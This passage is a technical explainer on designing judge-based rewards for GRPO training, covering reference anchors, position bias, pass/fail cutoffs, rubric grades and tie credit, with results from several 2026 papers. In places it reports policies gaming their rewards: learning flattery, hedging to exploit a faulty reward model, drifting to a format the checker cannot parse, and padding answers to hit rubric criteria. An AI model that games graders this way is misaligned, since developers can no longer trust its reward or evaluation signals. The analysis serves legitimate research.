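A rollout can also face several references, with the share of wins as its reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, take the references, which they call anchors, from a model that stays fixed during training. For n anchors, the reward is

α × (number of anchors that the rollout beats)

where α is a constant that GRPO's normalization cancels. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a small fixed set of references that span a range of quality, and ranks them before training. Each rollout meets all of them, and its reward is the share of matchups it wins. The researchers liken this to an Elo rating in chess. Elo gives more credit for beating a stronger player, but since every rollout meets the same opponents, the share of wins puts them in the same order.

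With n references the reward has n + 1 possible values instead of two, so groups in which every rollout gets the same reward become rarer. A mistaken verdict also does less harm, because it shifts the reward by only 1/n of the full range. Suppose one rollout would win 60% of its comparisons and a worse one 40%, and that the verdicts are independent. After one comparison each, the better rollout has the higher reward 36% of the time, the worse one has it 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. After eight comparisons each, these figures are 72%, 14% and 14%. The extra comparisons mostly turn ties into correct rankings, and barely reduce the number of wrong ones. Real verdicts are not independent, since a judge that overrates a flowery style will do so against every reference, and adding references does not correct that bias.

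A mixed set of references also keeps the difficulty useful for longer, because a weak policy can earn some reward by beating the worst references, while an improved policy still has the best ones to beat. It achieves within one comparison round what Lei and colleagues' schedule achieves over the course of training, but it requires more judge calls per rollout.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with judges that could only name a winner. Their baseline, a common method, sets the reward to the judge's probability that the rollout beats the current policy's most likely answer. They report that when the judge reasons before its verdict, this probability often collapses to nearly 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better one answer is. The table shows results with an 8-billion-parameter judge on three chat benchmarks.

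| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of beating one answer | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins against the other rollouts | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

Unlike the anchor method, the baseline has a single opponent, which improves along with the policy, and it uses a probability instead of a verdict. The table doesn't show which of these three differences matters most. A separate test of the number of anchors is more informative. Results improved with more anchors, and 8 or 16 were enough for a substantial gain. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because such a large set contains many near-duplicates, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

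Comparing the rollouts with one another, as in the table's second row, needs no reference and did nearly as well. When the judge compares every pair, the average reward in a group is the same however good the rollouts are. This doesn't harm learning, because GRPO subtracts the average anyway, but a developer can no longer see progress in the reward curve. The judge's verdicts can also contradict one another, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers resolved these contradictions by overruling the verdicts with the least support.

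Whether anchors reduce the number of judge calls depends on how many anchors and rollouts there are. Comparing all pairs among 16 rollouts takes 120 calls, and sorting the rollouts would take fewer. Comparing each rollout with 4 anchors takes 64 calls, and with 8 anchors 128. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient option for large groups, but the 8 to 16 anchors that worked well in their tests would not reduce the number of calls for groups of 8 or 16 rollouts.

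*Tournament Style RL* reports better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs without knowing their origin agreed.

### Which answer comes first

Judges with position bias usually prefer the first answer, as Lei and colleagues note. An instruction to ignore the order is easy to add, and both their prompt and Huang, Cheng and colleagues' prompt include one, but neither group relied on the judge to follow it.

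Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. A rollout as good as its reference then wins 60% of the time from the first position and 40% from the second. Judging the pair in both orders and averaging the two rewards gives the rollout an expected reward of 0.5. Another rule counts a win only if the rollout wins in both orders, and treats contradictory verdicts as a tie. If the two verdicts are independent, they would contradict each other on 52% of such pairs, so the reward for a tie would matter a great deal.

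Judging twice doubles the number of calls. Lei and colleagues avoided this by always placing the rollout second. They accepted the resulting bias toward the reference because they reasoned that the policy would have to write better answers to overcome it. All rollouts for a prompt face the same handicap, so it need not change their ranking. It does make them less likely to win, which helps when the reference is weak but makes wins even scarcer when it is strong. In their schedule, it also makes a rollout that is no better than the reference less likely to move the prompt up.

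Huang, Cheng and colleagues placed the rollout first, where the same bias would give it an advantage. Their prompt also tells the judge that the second answer is a "high-quality reference answer", which may bias the judge toward the reference. The two influences may not cancel out, and the balance could differ from one prompt to the next.

MiniMax instead tried to reduce bias in the judge's training data. One method it lists is "position-switched consistent judgment", which presumably means keeping the examples on which the preferred answer stayed the same after the two answers were swapped. A judge trained this way should depend less on the order of the answers, even when it judges each pair only once.

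Judges also make errors that are unrelated to the position of the answers. Lei and colleagues compared possible judges and found that agreement with human judges was 0.75 for Qwen-Plus, 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose Qwen-Plus because it was much cheaper and because benchmarks commonly use GPT and Claude models as judges, so training with one of those could have biased the final scores. The judge calls for a full training run cost about $54. Producing the references and scoring them beforehand cost about $609, mostly for Claude's answers.

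### Comparing answers or grading them

A judge could instead grade each rollout on its own. Lei and colleagues tried this with the same policy and data, and it raised the WritingBench score from 83.7 to 84.5, while comparing rollouts with Qwen-Plus's answers raised it to 87.0. Because the grading judge never saw a reference, the advantage may come from the extra information in a good answer as much as from the comparison itself.

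Huang, Cheng and colleagues' baselines help separate the two explanations. One judge graded rollouts from 1 to 10 using general instructions. Another gave the same kind of grade using 5 to 10 criteria that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for each prompt. The comparison judge compared each rollout with GPT-4o's answer. All three used the same judge model, and the figures are averages over six scores from five benchmarks.

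| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 with criteria for the prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Win or loss against GPT-4o's answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |

The comparison beat the plain grade by about four points on both models, even though it gives the policy only two possible rewards instead of ten. The grade with criteria did just as well as the comparison. The plain grader seems to lack specific information about what a good answer to the prompt contains, which either an answer to compare against or a list of criteria can provide.

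GPT-4o wrote the references and also judged the benchmarks, which may have favoured the policies trained to beat its answers. The comparison's advantage also did not hold on every benchmark. With both models, the plain grade produced better policies on an older version of Arena-Hard and on a creative writing benchmark.

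## Where to set the cutoff between pass and fail

A judge's verdict is a point on an ordered scale, such as a grade from 1 to 10, the probability that the judge answers "yes", or loss, tie and win. To get a binary reward, a developer sets a cutoff on the scale. Rollouts at or above the cutoff get 1, and those below it get 0.

A plain yes-or-no verdict has a cutoff too. Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word it could output next. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the logits for "yes" and "no", the judge's probability of "yes", leaving all other words aside, is

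e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₀)

At temperature zero, the judge outputs whichever word has the higher logit, so it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" relative to "no" is above ½. A developer who can read this probability can raise the cutoff, for example to 0.8, or use the probability itself as a finer reward. If the judge's possible verdicts are loss, tie and win, only two cutoffs are useful, and the choice between them determines whether a tie earns the reward.

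### How the cutoff changes the advantages

Let p be the share of a group's rollouts that pass. The mean reward is then p, so a pass lies 1 − p above the mean and a fail lies p below it. The variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a fail = −√(p/(1 − p))

Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.

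The cutoff determines p. Suppose a judge grades eight explanations of why ice floats on a scale of 1 to 10 and gives them 9, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3. The table shows each rollout's advantage under three cutoffs and when the grade itself is the reward.

| Grade | Cutoff 4 | Cutoff 6 | Cutoff 8 | Grade as reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | +0.38 | +1.00 | +2.65 | +1.82 |
| 7 (two rollouts) | +0.38 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.70 |
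| 6 | +0.38 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.14 |
| 5 (two rollouts) | +0.38 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| 4 | +0.38 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.98 |
| 3 | −2.65 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −1.54 |

With the cutoff at 4, the policy mostly learns to avoid what made the worst explanation bad, and the best explanation gets the same reward as the one graded 4. With the cutoff at 8, the policy mostly learns to repeat the best explanation, and training discourages the 7s as much as the 3. A cutoff of 3 or 10 would give every explanation in the group the same reward.

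The middle cutoff also gives the group more total weight. The advantages of the passing rollouts add up to 8√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the eight rollouts that pass. The total is 4 when four pass and 2.65 when one or seven do.

With a binary reward, the judge's errors matter only near the cutoff. If the judge had graded the 6 as a 5, that rollout's advantage with the cutoff at 6 would have dropped from +1.00 to −0.77. With the grade itself as the reward, it would have dropped only from +0.14 to −0.35. Grading the 9 as an 8 would change nothing under any of the three cutoffs. It therefore helps to put the cutoff where few rollouts fall. Raising the cutoff also trades false positives for false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

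### How the cutoff affects uniform groups

If each rollout in a group of any size G passes independently with probability p, the share of uniform groups is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Probability of a pass | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |

An average pass rate near one half doesn't guarantee useful groups. If the probability of passing is 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.05 on the other half, then half of all rollouts pass, but in 66% of groups of eight, the rollouts either all pass or all fail. A single cutoff for all prompts can easily produce this pattern when some prompts are much harder than others.

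The pass rate also rises as the policy improves. Half the rollouts may reach the cutoff at the start of training, and 95% may reach it later. By then, two thirds of the groups provide no training signal because all their rollouts pass. Raising the cutoff restores the mix of passes and failures within groups, but average rewards from before and after the change are then no longer comparable.

### The case for coarse rewards

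Using the grade as the reward avoids most uniform groups without a cutoff, but *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine scores have a serious fault of their own. The paper studies reward models, which are language models trained to score the quality of an answer without a reference answer. They usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. They often give different scores to equally good answers, which the paper calls oversensitivity.

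One test prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, so several names are correct. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles. It gave Jack Sock, who won no title that year, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. The gap between the two correct answers was 36 times the gap between Farah and Sock. A cutoff of −17 would pass five of the six correct answers tested and reject both wrong ones.

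GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so even a tiny difference in score can become a strong training signal. If four of eight equally good answers score 0.91 and the other four 0.90, their advantages are +1 and −1. If the higher-scoring four share a habit, such as flattering the user, the policy learns that habit. With a cutoff at 0.5, all eight answers would pass and have zero advantage, which is correct because they are equally good.

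Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties of a reward, given a tolerance ε below which a difference doesn't count:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that the scores of two equally good answers differ by no more than ε.

Their main theorem assumes that the answers to a prompt are either good or bad, with no differences in quality within each class. It also assumes that the score is

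s × u + d + noise

where u is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and s and d are constants that can differ between prompts. The noise is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, so the scores of good and bad answers never overlap. With s = 1 and d = 0, for example, bad answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5.

With the tolerance ε measured in units of s, the raw score has a discriminative ability of 1 − ε²/2 and a specificity of ε(2 − ε). A larger tolerance ignores more noise but also more real differences. The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε², which peaks at 5/6 when ε = 2/3. A cutoff midway between the two classes, at 0.5 in the example, passes every good answer and fails every bad one, so both measures are 1. The researchers also show that a well-placed cutoff beats the raw score when normally distributed noise makes the classes overlap slightly.

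A badly placed cutoff loses this advantage. If the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 1.0, the middle of the good class, half of the good answers fail. A good answer then gets a higher reward than a bad one only half the time. Two good answers get the same reward half the time, and two bad ones always do. If pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers are equally common, answers in the same class get the same reward 75% of the time. The average of the two measures is then 62.5%, below the raw score's best of 83.3%.

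The right cutoff also depends on the prompt, because s and d do. A fixed cutoff on a 1–10 grade can't adjust for this. Comparing each rollout with a reference answer gives every prompt its own standard, but the reference may not fall between the good and bad answers in quality.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the median score of the answers to each prompt as the cutoff, using benchmark prompts with varying numbers of correct answers. The table shows the average of discriminative ability and specificity, in percent, for four reward models.

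| Reward model | Raw score | Median cutoff | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 62.9 | 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 70.7 |

The median cutoff did worse than the raw score on all four models. It passes about half of the answers regardless of how many are correct, so with six correct answers and two wrong ones it must fail two correct ones. Under GRPO, a median cutoff would produce very few uniform groups, but partly by passing some answers and failing others of equal quality. The share of uniform groups is therefore a poor guide to the cutoff on its own.

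The last column shows the researchers' own method, which usually produces more than two reward levels:

1. They score each answer four extra times, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units each time. The spread of the scores indicates how uncertain the model is.
2. From the scores and their spreads, they estimate the probability that any two answers differ by less than a set amount.
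3. They put answers in the same cluster only if this probability is high for every pair in it.
4. They rank the clusters by average score and use the rank as the reward.

The improvement in specificity had a cost. On GRM, clustering raised specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%.

To test the effect on training, the researchers built a reward model with a known fault. Four fifths of its training pairs favoured answers that followed instructions, and the rest favoured answers with words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw score at first followed instructions better, then got worse and filled its answers with hedges. It answered one riddle with "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". A policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less and kept most of its gains.

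They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the four ordinary reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting. On three benchmarks, this gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the researchers count the other 14 as no different. In one of those 14, the score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with clustering. They trace the drop to a single run in which the policy answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred with raw rewards. The experiments support merging scores that a reward model can't reliably separate, but none of the runs used a single cutoff.

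### The case against pass or fail

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, examines the information that a single cutoff discards. Cole's judge has no reference answer. It uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and gives a verdict on each criterion. Cole treats each pass/fail verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score s with a fixed cutoff τ. Suppose training changes every score to

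s′ = τ + k(s − τ)

where k is positive. Scores move away from the cutoff if k is above 1 and toward it if k is below 1, but none of them crosses it, so every verdict stays the same.

With the cutoff at 6 and k = ½, the best score among the same eight graded explanations falls from 9 to 7.5 and the worst rises from 3 to 4.5, but all eight rewards are unchanged. Adding a middle grade, "partly met", for scores from 4 up to 6 reveals the change, because the explanation that rose from 3 to 4.5 moves from "not met" to "partly met".

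The same ambiguity affects averages over many rollouts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pass rate at a cutoff τ depends only on (μ − τ)/σ. A mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1 both give a pass rate of 31% at a cutoff of 6. Adding a second cutoff at 4 distinguishes them, because the middle grade, between the cutoffs, contains 38% of the rollouts in the first case and 62% in the second. Two fixed cutoffs give two such ratios, which are enough to calculate both μ and σ.

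Cole proves a version of this for several criteria at once. With one cutoff per criterion, a stretch of the scores can't be detected even from a complete record of which criteria passed together. Three grades per criterion are enough to detect it if the scores have a joint normal distribution and the cutoffs stay fixed, and further grades add nothing under these assumptions. If the scores aren't normal, a third grade still reveals some changes, but no scale with finitely many grades can show movement within a grade.

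A continuous score would also fail to distinguish a real improvement in the policy from a flattering style that raised every criterion in the same proportions. Cole constructed two sets of scores whose predicted accuracies differed by 18 percentage points but whose grades were distributed identically. Only outside evidence, such as scores from an independent grader, can distinguish such cases.

Cole trained 4-billion-parameter policies on mathematics, science and health questions, and a 27-billion-parameter judge graded each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The rubric had seven criteria for mathematics and seven for science. Cole fitted the model to the grades and then stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 outputs would detect each stretch at least 96.5%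 of the time. This figure is optimistic because the test uses the exact distribution of grades before and after the change.

These stretches were calculated from fitted scores, and Cole's searches of real training outputs found no harmful policy change that the judge failed to detect. Treating the cutoffs as fixed was also only an approximation, because they drifted by more than sampling noise would explain in both mathematics and science.

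On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with four criteria, part of the model failed. Cole describes ordinary improvement as a change in a single factor that affects every criterion. For mathematics and science, this predicted the later grades better than assuming that nothing had changed. For HealthBench, it predicted them worse:

| Error in predicting | Single factor | No change |
| --- | --- | --- |
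| Share of each grade, mathematics | 0.119 | 0.322 |
| Share of each grade, science | 0.076 | 0.314 |
| Share of each grade, HealthBench | 0.142 | 0.106 |
| Agreement between criteria, mathematics | 0.089 | 0.206 |
| Agreement between criteria, science | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| Agreement between criteria, HealthBench | 0.149 | 0.080 |

Cole suggests that the health questions were so varied that training changed different criteria separately. If so, no single factor explains the changes, which undermines the description of ordinary improvement and of which harmful changes could imitate it. The proof about the third grade doesn't assume a single factor, and a stretch leaves pass/fail verdicts unchanged whatever the distribution.

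### Whether the two arguments conflict

Viswanathan and colleagues want equally good answers to get the same reward, while Cole wants someone who sees only the verdicts to be able to notice that the underlying scores have changed. If answers are either good or bad and all other differences in score are noise, Cole's stretch changes only the noise, and a well-placed cutoff discards no useful information.

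If an answer can also be partly right, both arguments support using a third grade. A single cutoff gives a partly right answer the same reward as either a right one or a wrong one, which lowers discriminative ability and removes Cole's middle grade. Clustering can keep all three levels if the reward model separates them reliably.

When nobody knows how many real levels of quality there are, Cole recommends keeping at least three grades and rewarding them with 0, 0.5 and 1, while Viswanathan and colleagues would merge grades that the scorer can't tell apart. A developer can partly satisfy both by recording every grade but using a binary reward. Recording the grades is enough for monitoring. Cole's proof concerns only what an observer can detect, so it doesn't show that a policy learns more when the middle grade earns half the reward. GRPO doesn't directly encourage a stretch that changes no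 verdict, although one could arise as a side effect of training.

### Training with coarser and finer verdicts

The following experiments compared coarser and finer rewards in training runs. None gave the judge a reference answer, so they are only indirect evidence about reference-answer judges.

**Token probabilities.** *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a pilot in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger model than the policy, judged whether it had written each rollout itself, without a rubric or a reference. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics and programming with four forms of the judge's answer as the reward, using one random seed. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points.

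| Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary verdict, cutoff at ½ | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |
| Probability of "yes" | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Difference between the logits | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Logarithm of the probability | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |

The standard errors of the mean gains were about two points, so the binary verdict was not clearly worse than the plain probability. The logarithm's lead over the probability can't come from extra information, because both put the rollouts in the same order and differ only in the spacing between rewards. Suppose the judge gives four rollouts probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.02. With the probability as the reward, the two weakest get advantages of −0.77 and −1.20. With its logarithm, they get −0.25 and −1.53, so most of the penalty falls on the rollout with the lowest probability. A cutoff at ½ fails all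 four, so the policy learns nothing from them.

The cutoff was probably too high for this judge. Before training, the judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.32 on mathematics and 0.35 on programming. The pilot didn't test a lower cutoff, so its results don't show how well a binary reward would have done with a better one.

In the main experiments, with three seeds, the logarithm left at most 1.1% of groups uniform. A program that checked correctness and returned 0 or 1 left 74% to 93% of them uniform, yet it produced the better policy on mathematics (71.9% against 68.8%) and programming (47.0% against 44.3%). On two other tasks, the logarithm did about one point better, which is within the variation between seeds. A correct binary reward can therefore produce a better policy even when most groups are uniform.

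Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, but a developer can still get a finer reward from such a judge by asking it the same question several times. The researchers asked GPT-5 Mini ten times per rollout and used log((m + 1)/12) as the reward, where m is the number of "yes" answers. In single runs, accuracy rose on three of four tasks but fell by 22.7 points on mathematics. On that task, the judge had accepted 85% of the answers from the start, and the policy gradually shifted to a format that the evaluation program couldn't read.

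In *SERPO*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied token probabilities to rubrics. A copy of the starting model wrote the criteria, and another copy reasoned about each one before answering whether the rollout met it. A 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 32.3 to 49.8 on HealthBench when the reward used the probabilities of these verdicts, and to 46.7 when it used plain pass/fail verdicts. This 3.1-point advantage is somewhat surprising, since Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found that a judge's probabilities often collapse to nearly 0 or 1 after it reasons. On two other medical benchmarks, the advantage was only 1.5 and 0.1 points.

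In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each rubric criterion. They trained two small policies with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-20b. A third, still stronger model scored the results on a scale where 1 is best. Each table cell shows the score with true/false verdicts, then the score with ratings.

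| Judge and policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.140, 0.139 | 0.266, 0.255 | 0.371, 0.400 | 0.302, 0.333 |
| Weaker, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.260, 0.252 | 0.313, 0.315 | 0.558, 0.555 | 0.516, 0.505 |
| Stronger, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.158, 0.164 | 0.280, 0.285 | 0.383, 0.402 | 0.334, 0.349 |
| Stronger, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.261, 0.269 | 0.321, 0.326 | 0.557, 0.589 | 0.522, 0.520 |

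With the stronger judge, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, but with the weaker judge they did better in only three of eight. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A finer scale seems to help only if the judge can use it, which fits Viswanathan and colleagues' argument.

The stronger judge's ratings generally trained better policies than its true/false verdicts did, although the ratings agreed less often with a panel of three larger models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better policies to finer distinctions between rollouts. Ratings reduced the share of uniform groups in seven of eight settings. Each true/false reward was a weighted average over several criteria, so it was not strictly binary. A single verdict per rollout would lose more detail.

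In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy mainly on medical questions. Three models wrote the rubrics, with reference answers available for some questions, but the judge scored rollouts using only the finished criteria. In one run, it gave each criterion 1 if met and 0 if not. In another, it gave +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for a false statement.

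The extra grade changes how answers rank. Suppose one answer covers two of three criteria correctly and makes a false claim about the third, while another covers one correctly and leaves out the other two. Their binary rewards are 2/3 and 1/3, but with three grades both get 1/3.

| Reward | Six medical benchmarks | Three other benchmarks | Instruction following (one of the three) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
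| No training | 45.98 | 70.59 | 87.25 |
| Two grades | 49.26 | 64.69 | 45.29 |
| Three grades | 51.51 | 62.96 | 44.36 |
| Three grades, with comparisons in uniform groups | 51.76 | 74.27 | 74.68 |

Adding a third grade raised the medical average by 2.25 points and lowered the other average by 1.73. Zhu and colleagues suspect that two grades encouraged long answers that touched on many criteria, since false statements did not lower the reward. The runs with two grades did reach higher training rewards despite a lower medical average.

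In the run in the last row, a judge compared pairs of rollouts whenever all eight in a group had the same reward. Its preferences affected 90 of roughly 15,500 groups, yet the instruction-following score was 30 points higher than without the comparisons. So few groups seem unlikely to have caused such a large change. Each variant was trained with one seed, so ordinary variation between runs may explain much of it, and could also explain the 2.25-point gain from the third grade.

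## Counting ties as success, as failure or as half

When a comparison judge can declare a tie, the developer has to decide how much reward a tie with the reference earns. This amount is the tie credit, c. A win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, so a rollout's expected reward is

P(win) + c · P(tie)

The reward is binary when a tie counts as c = 0 or c = 1, but it has three levels when c = 0.5, the value Lei and colleagues used in their writing experiments.

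### What each tie credit rewards

When a tie counts as success (c = 1), the expected reward equals 1 − P(loss), because the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss add up to 1. The policy can raise it only by losing less often, and turning a tie into a win adds nothing. If the judge declares a tie whenever two answers are equally good, a policy that always matches the reference in quality earns the full reward and gains nothing by surpassing it.

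When ties count as failures (c = 0), the expected reward is P(win). A rollout as good as the reference then earns 0, the same as a much worse one, and under the same ideal judge a policy that always matches the reference earns no reward.

With c = 0.5 the expected reward is

½ + ½ · (P(win) − P(loss))

With half credit for ties, the expected reward depends only on the difference between the win rate and the loss rate. Suppose a policy is exactly as good as the reference and the judge is unbiased, so wins and losses are equally likely. If the judge calls 10% of comparisons ties, the expected reward is 0.45 when ties count as failure (c = 0) and 0.55 when they count as success (c = 1). If it calls 80% of them ties, the expected rewards are 0.10 and 0.90. With half credit, the expected reward is 0.5 in both cases.

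People who evaluate finished models also have to choose how to count ties, and the choice can change their conclusions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting point, using four language models and a group of people as judges. The first three columns of numbers show the majority verdicts in percent, counting as a tie every human verdict that was neither a win nor a loss. The last three show the score under each way of counting ties.

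| Judges | Win | Tie | Loss | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 63.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
| People | 50.7 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 50.7 | 71.0 | 91.3 |

The language models seem to rate the trained policy higher than the people do if only wins count as success, but lower if ties count as well. The main difference is that the people, who were not experts, declared more ties.

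*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores and counts a tie as a win for neither side. Two agents tie only if their scores are equal to three decimals. This happened in 4 of 168 pairs on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on another, so a different rule would have changed little. In general, counting ties as successes (c = 1) instead of failures (c = 0) raises the average reward by exactly the share of ties.

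### Tie credit in groups of eight

Under GRPO, the tie credit also affects how many groups are uniform. With c = 0 or c = 1, the formula from the previous section applies, with p as the probability of a pass. With half credit, a group is uniform only if all eight verdicts are the same, which has the probability

P(win)⁸ + P(tie)⁸ + P(loss)⁸

An early policy might win 20% of its comparisons, tie 50% and lose 30%, while a later one might win 60%, tie 35% and lose 5%.

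| Policy | Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Expected reward | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Early | Uniform groups | 17% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Later | Expected reward | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Later | Uniform groups | 2% | 2% | 66% |

For the early policy, c = 1 produces fewer uniform groups than c = 0, because a pass rate of 70% is closer to one half than a pass rate of 20%. For the later policy, c = 1 makes two thirds of the groups uniform and therefore useless. Nearly all of these groups contain both wins and ties, which the judge distinguished but c = 1 rewards equally.

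Half credit does well with both policies because its effect depends on the outcomes in the group. If a group contains no wins, its rewards are 0 and 0.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as with rewards of 0 and 1, and half credit acts like c = 1. If a group contains no losses, its rewards are 0.5 and 1, and half credit acts like c = 0. The table gives the advantages of a win, a tie and a loss, in that order, for three groups.

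| Group | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ties, 3 losses | –, 0, 0 | –, +0.77, −1.29 | –, +0.77, −1.29 |
| 5 wins, 3 ties | +0.77, −1.29, – | +0.77, −1.29, – | 0, 0, – |
| 2 wins, 4 ties, 2 losses | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.41, 0, −1.41 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

Any credit strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same advantages as half credit in the first two groups. Using 0.3 or 0.8 instead of 0.5 changes the advantages only when a group contains wins, ties and losses.

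The last group also shows how the tie credit affects risk-taking. Suppose the four ties come from a safe strategy that always ties, and the other four rollouts come from a bold strategy that wins half the time and loses half the time. With c = 0, the bold rollouts have an average advantage of +0.58 and the safe ones −0.58. With c = 1 the signs are reversed, and with half credit both averages are zero. More generally, a guaranteed tie has a higher expected reward than a gamble between winning and losing whenever c is greater than the gamble's chance of winning.

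A developer who wants half credit but a strictly binary reward could toss a coin to score each tie as 1 or 0. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the same idea to describe people who must pick the better of two answers even when they see no difference. If they pick at random in those cases, an answer is chosen with probability P(win) + ½ · P(tie), which is the expected reward under half credit.

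Breaking ties by coin toss has the same average effect as giving half credit, but it adds noise. If all eight rollouts in a group are ties, half credit gives each an advantage of zero. Coin tosses would give all eight the same reward less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, training would encourage some rollouts and discourage others at random.

*Follow the Winners* (2026) reports a similar problem with an algorithm that compares pairs of earlier samples from a buffer and learns from the winners. If one option succeeds 99% of the time and another 95%, most comparisons are ties between two successes. With random tie-breaking, the better option wins only 52% of the time. In the paper's simulations, random tie-breaking made learning noisy when the buffer was small, and a larger buffer reduced the noise but slowed learning. GRPO was more stable because its advantages are zero when rewards are equal.

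### Where ties come from

A judge may declare a tie because the two answers are equally good or because it can't detect the difference between them. If a developer runs the judge on every pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as ties, position bias produces more ties.

Many of a judge's ties can hide a real difference between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks one of several answers to a prompt. The judge, GPT-5, graded each answer separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different grades. In the main benchmark, it gave equal grades to 66.5% of the pairs of similar answers. The reference scores, which served as the standard of correctness, were equal for only 16.1% of the pairs.

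Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie as one of the options. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate grades to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate grades were equal although the oracle preferred one answer. Direct comparison picked one answer in 97.9% of these pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the oracle's gap between the answers was small to 94.1% when it was large.

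These 3,662 pairs made up about 87% of all pairs with equal grades, so most ties came from the grading method. The same model could usually find the better answer once it saw both. But direct comparison had a less consistent advantage in stricter tests with four candidates and a limited number of judge calls. Landesberg also measured selection among finished answers and did not train a policy.

For a reward, the method of judging can matter more than the credit given to ties. If a developer grades the rollout and the reference separately and then compares the grades, a tie rate like Landesberg's would make the pass rate 60 percentage points higher when ties count as success (c = 1) than when they count as failure (c = 0). If the judge compares the two answers directly, the difference would be about four points.

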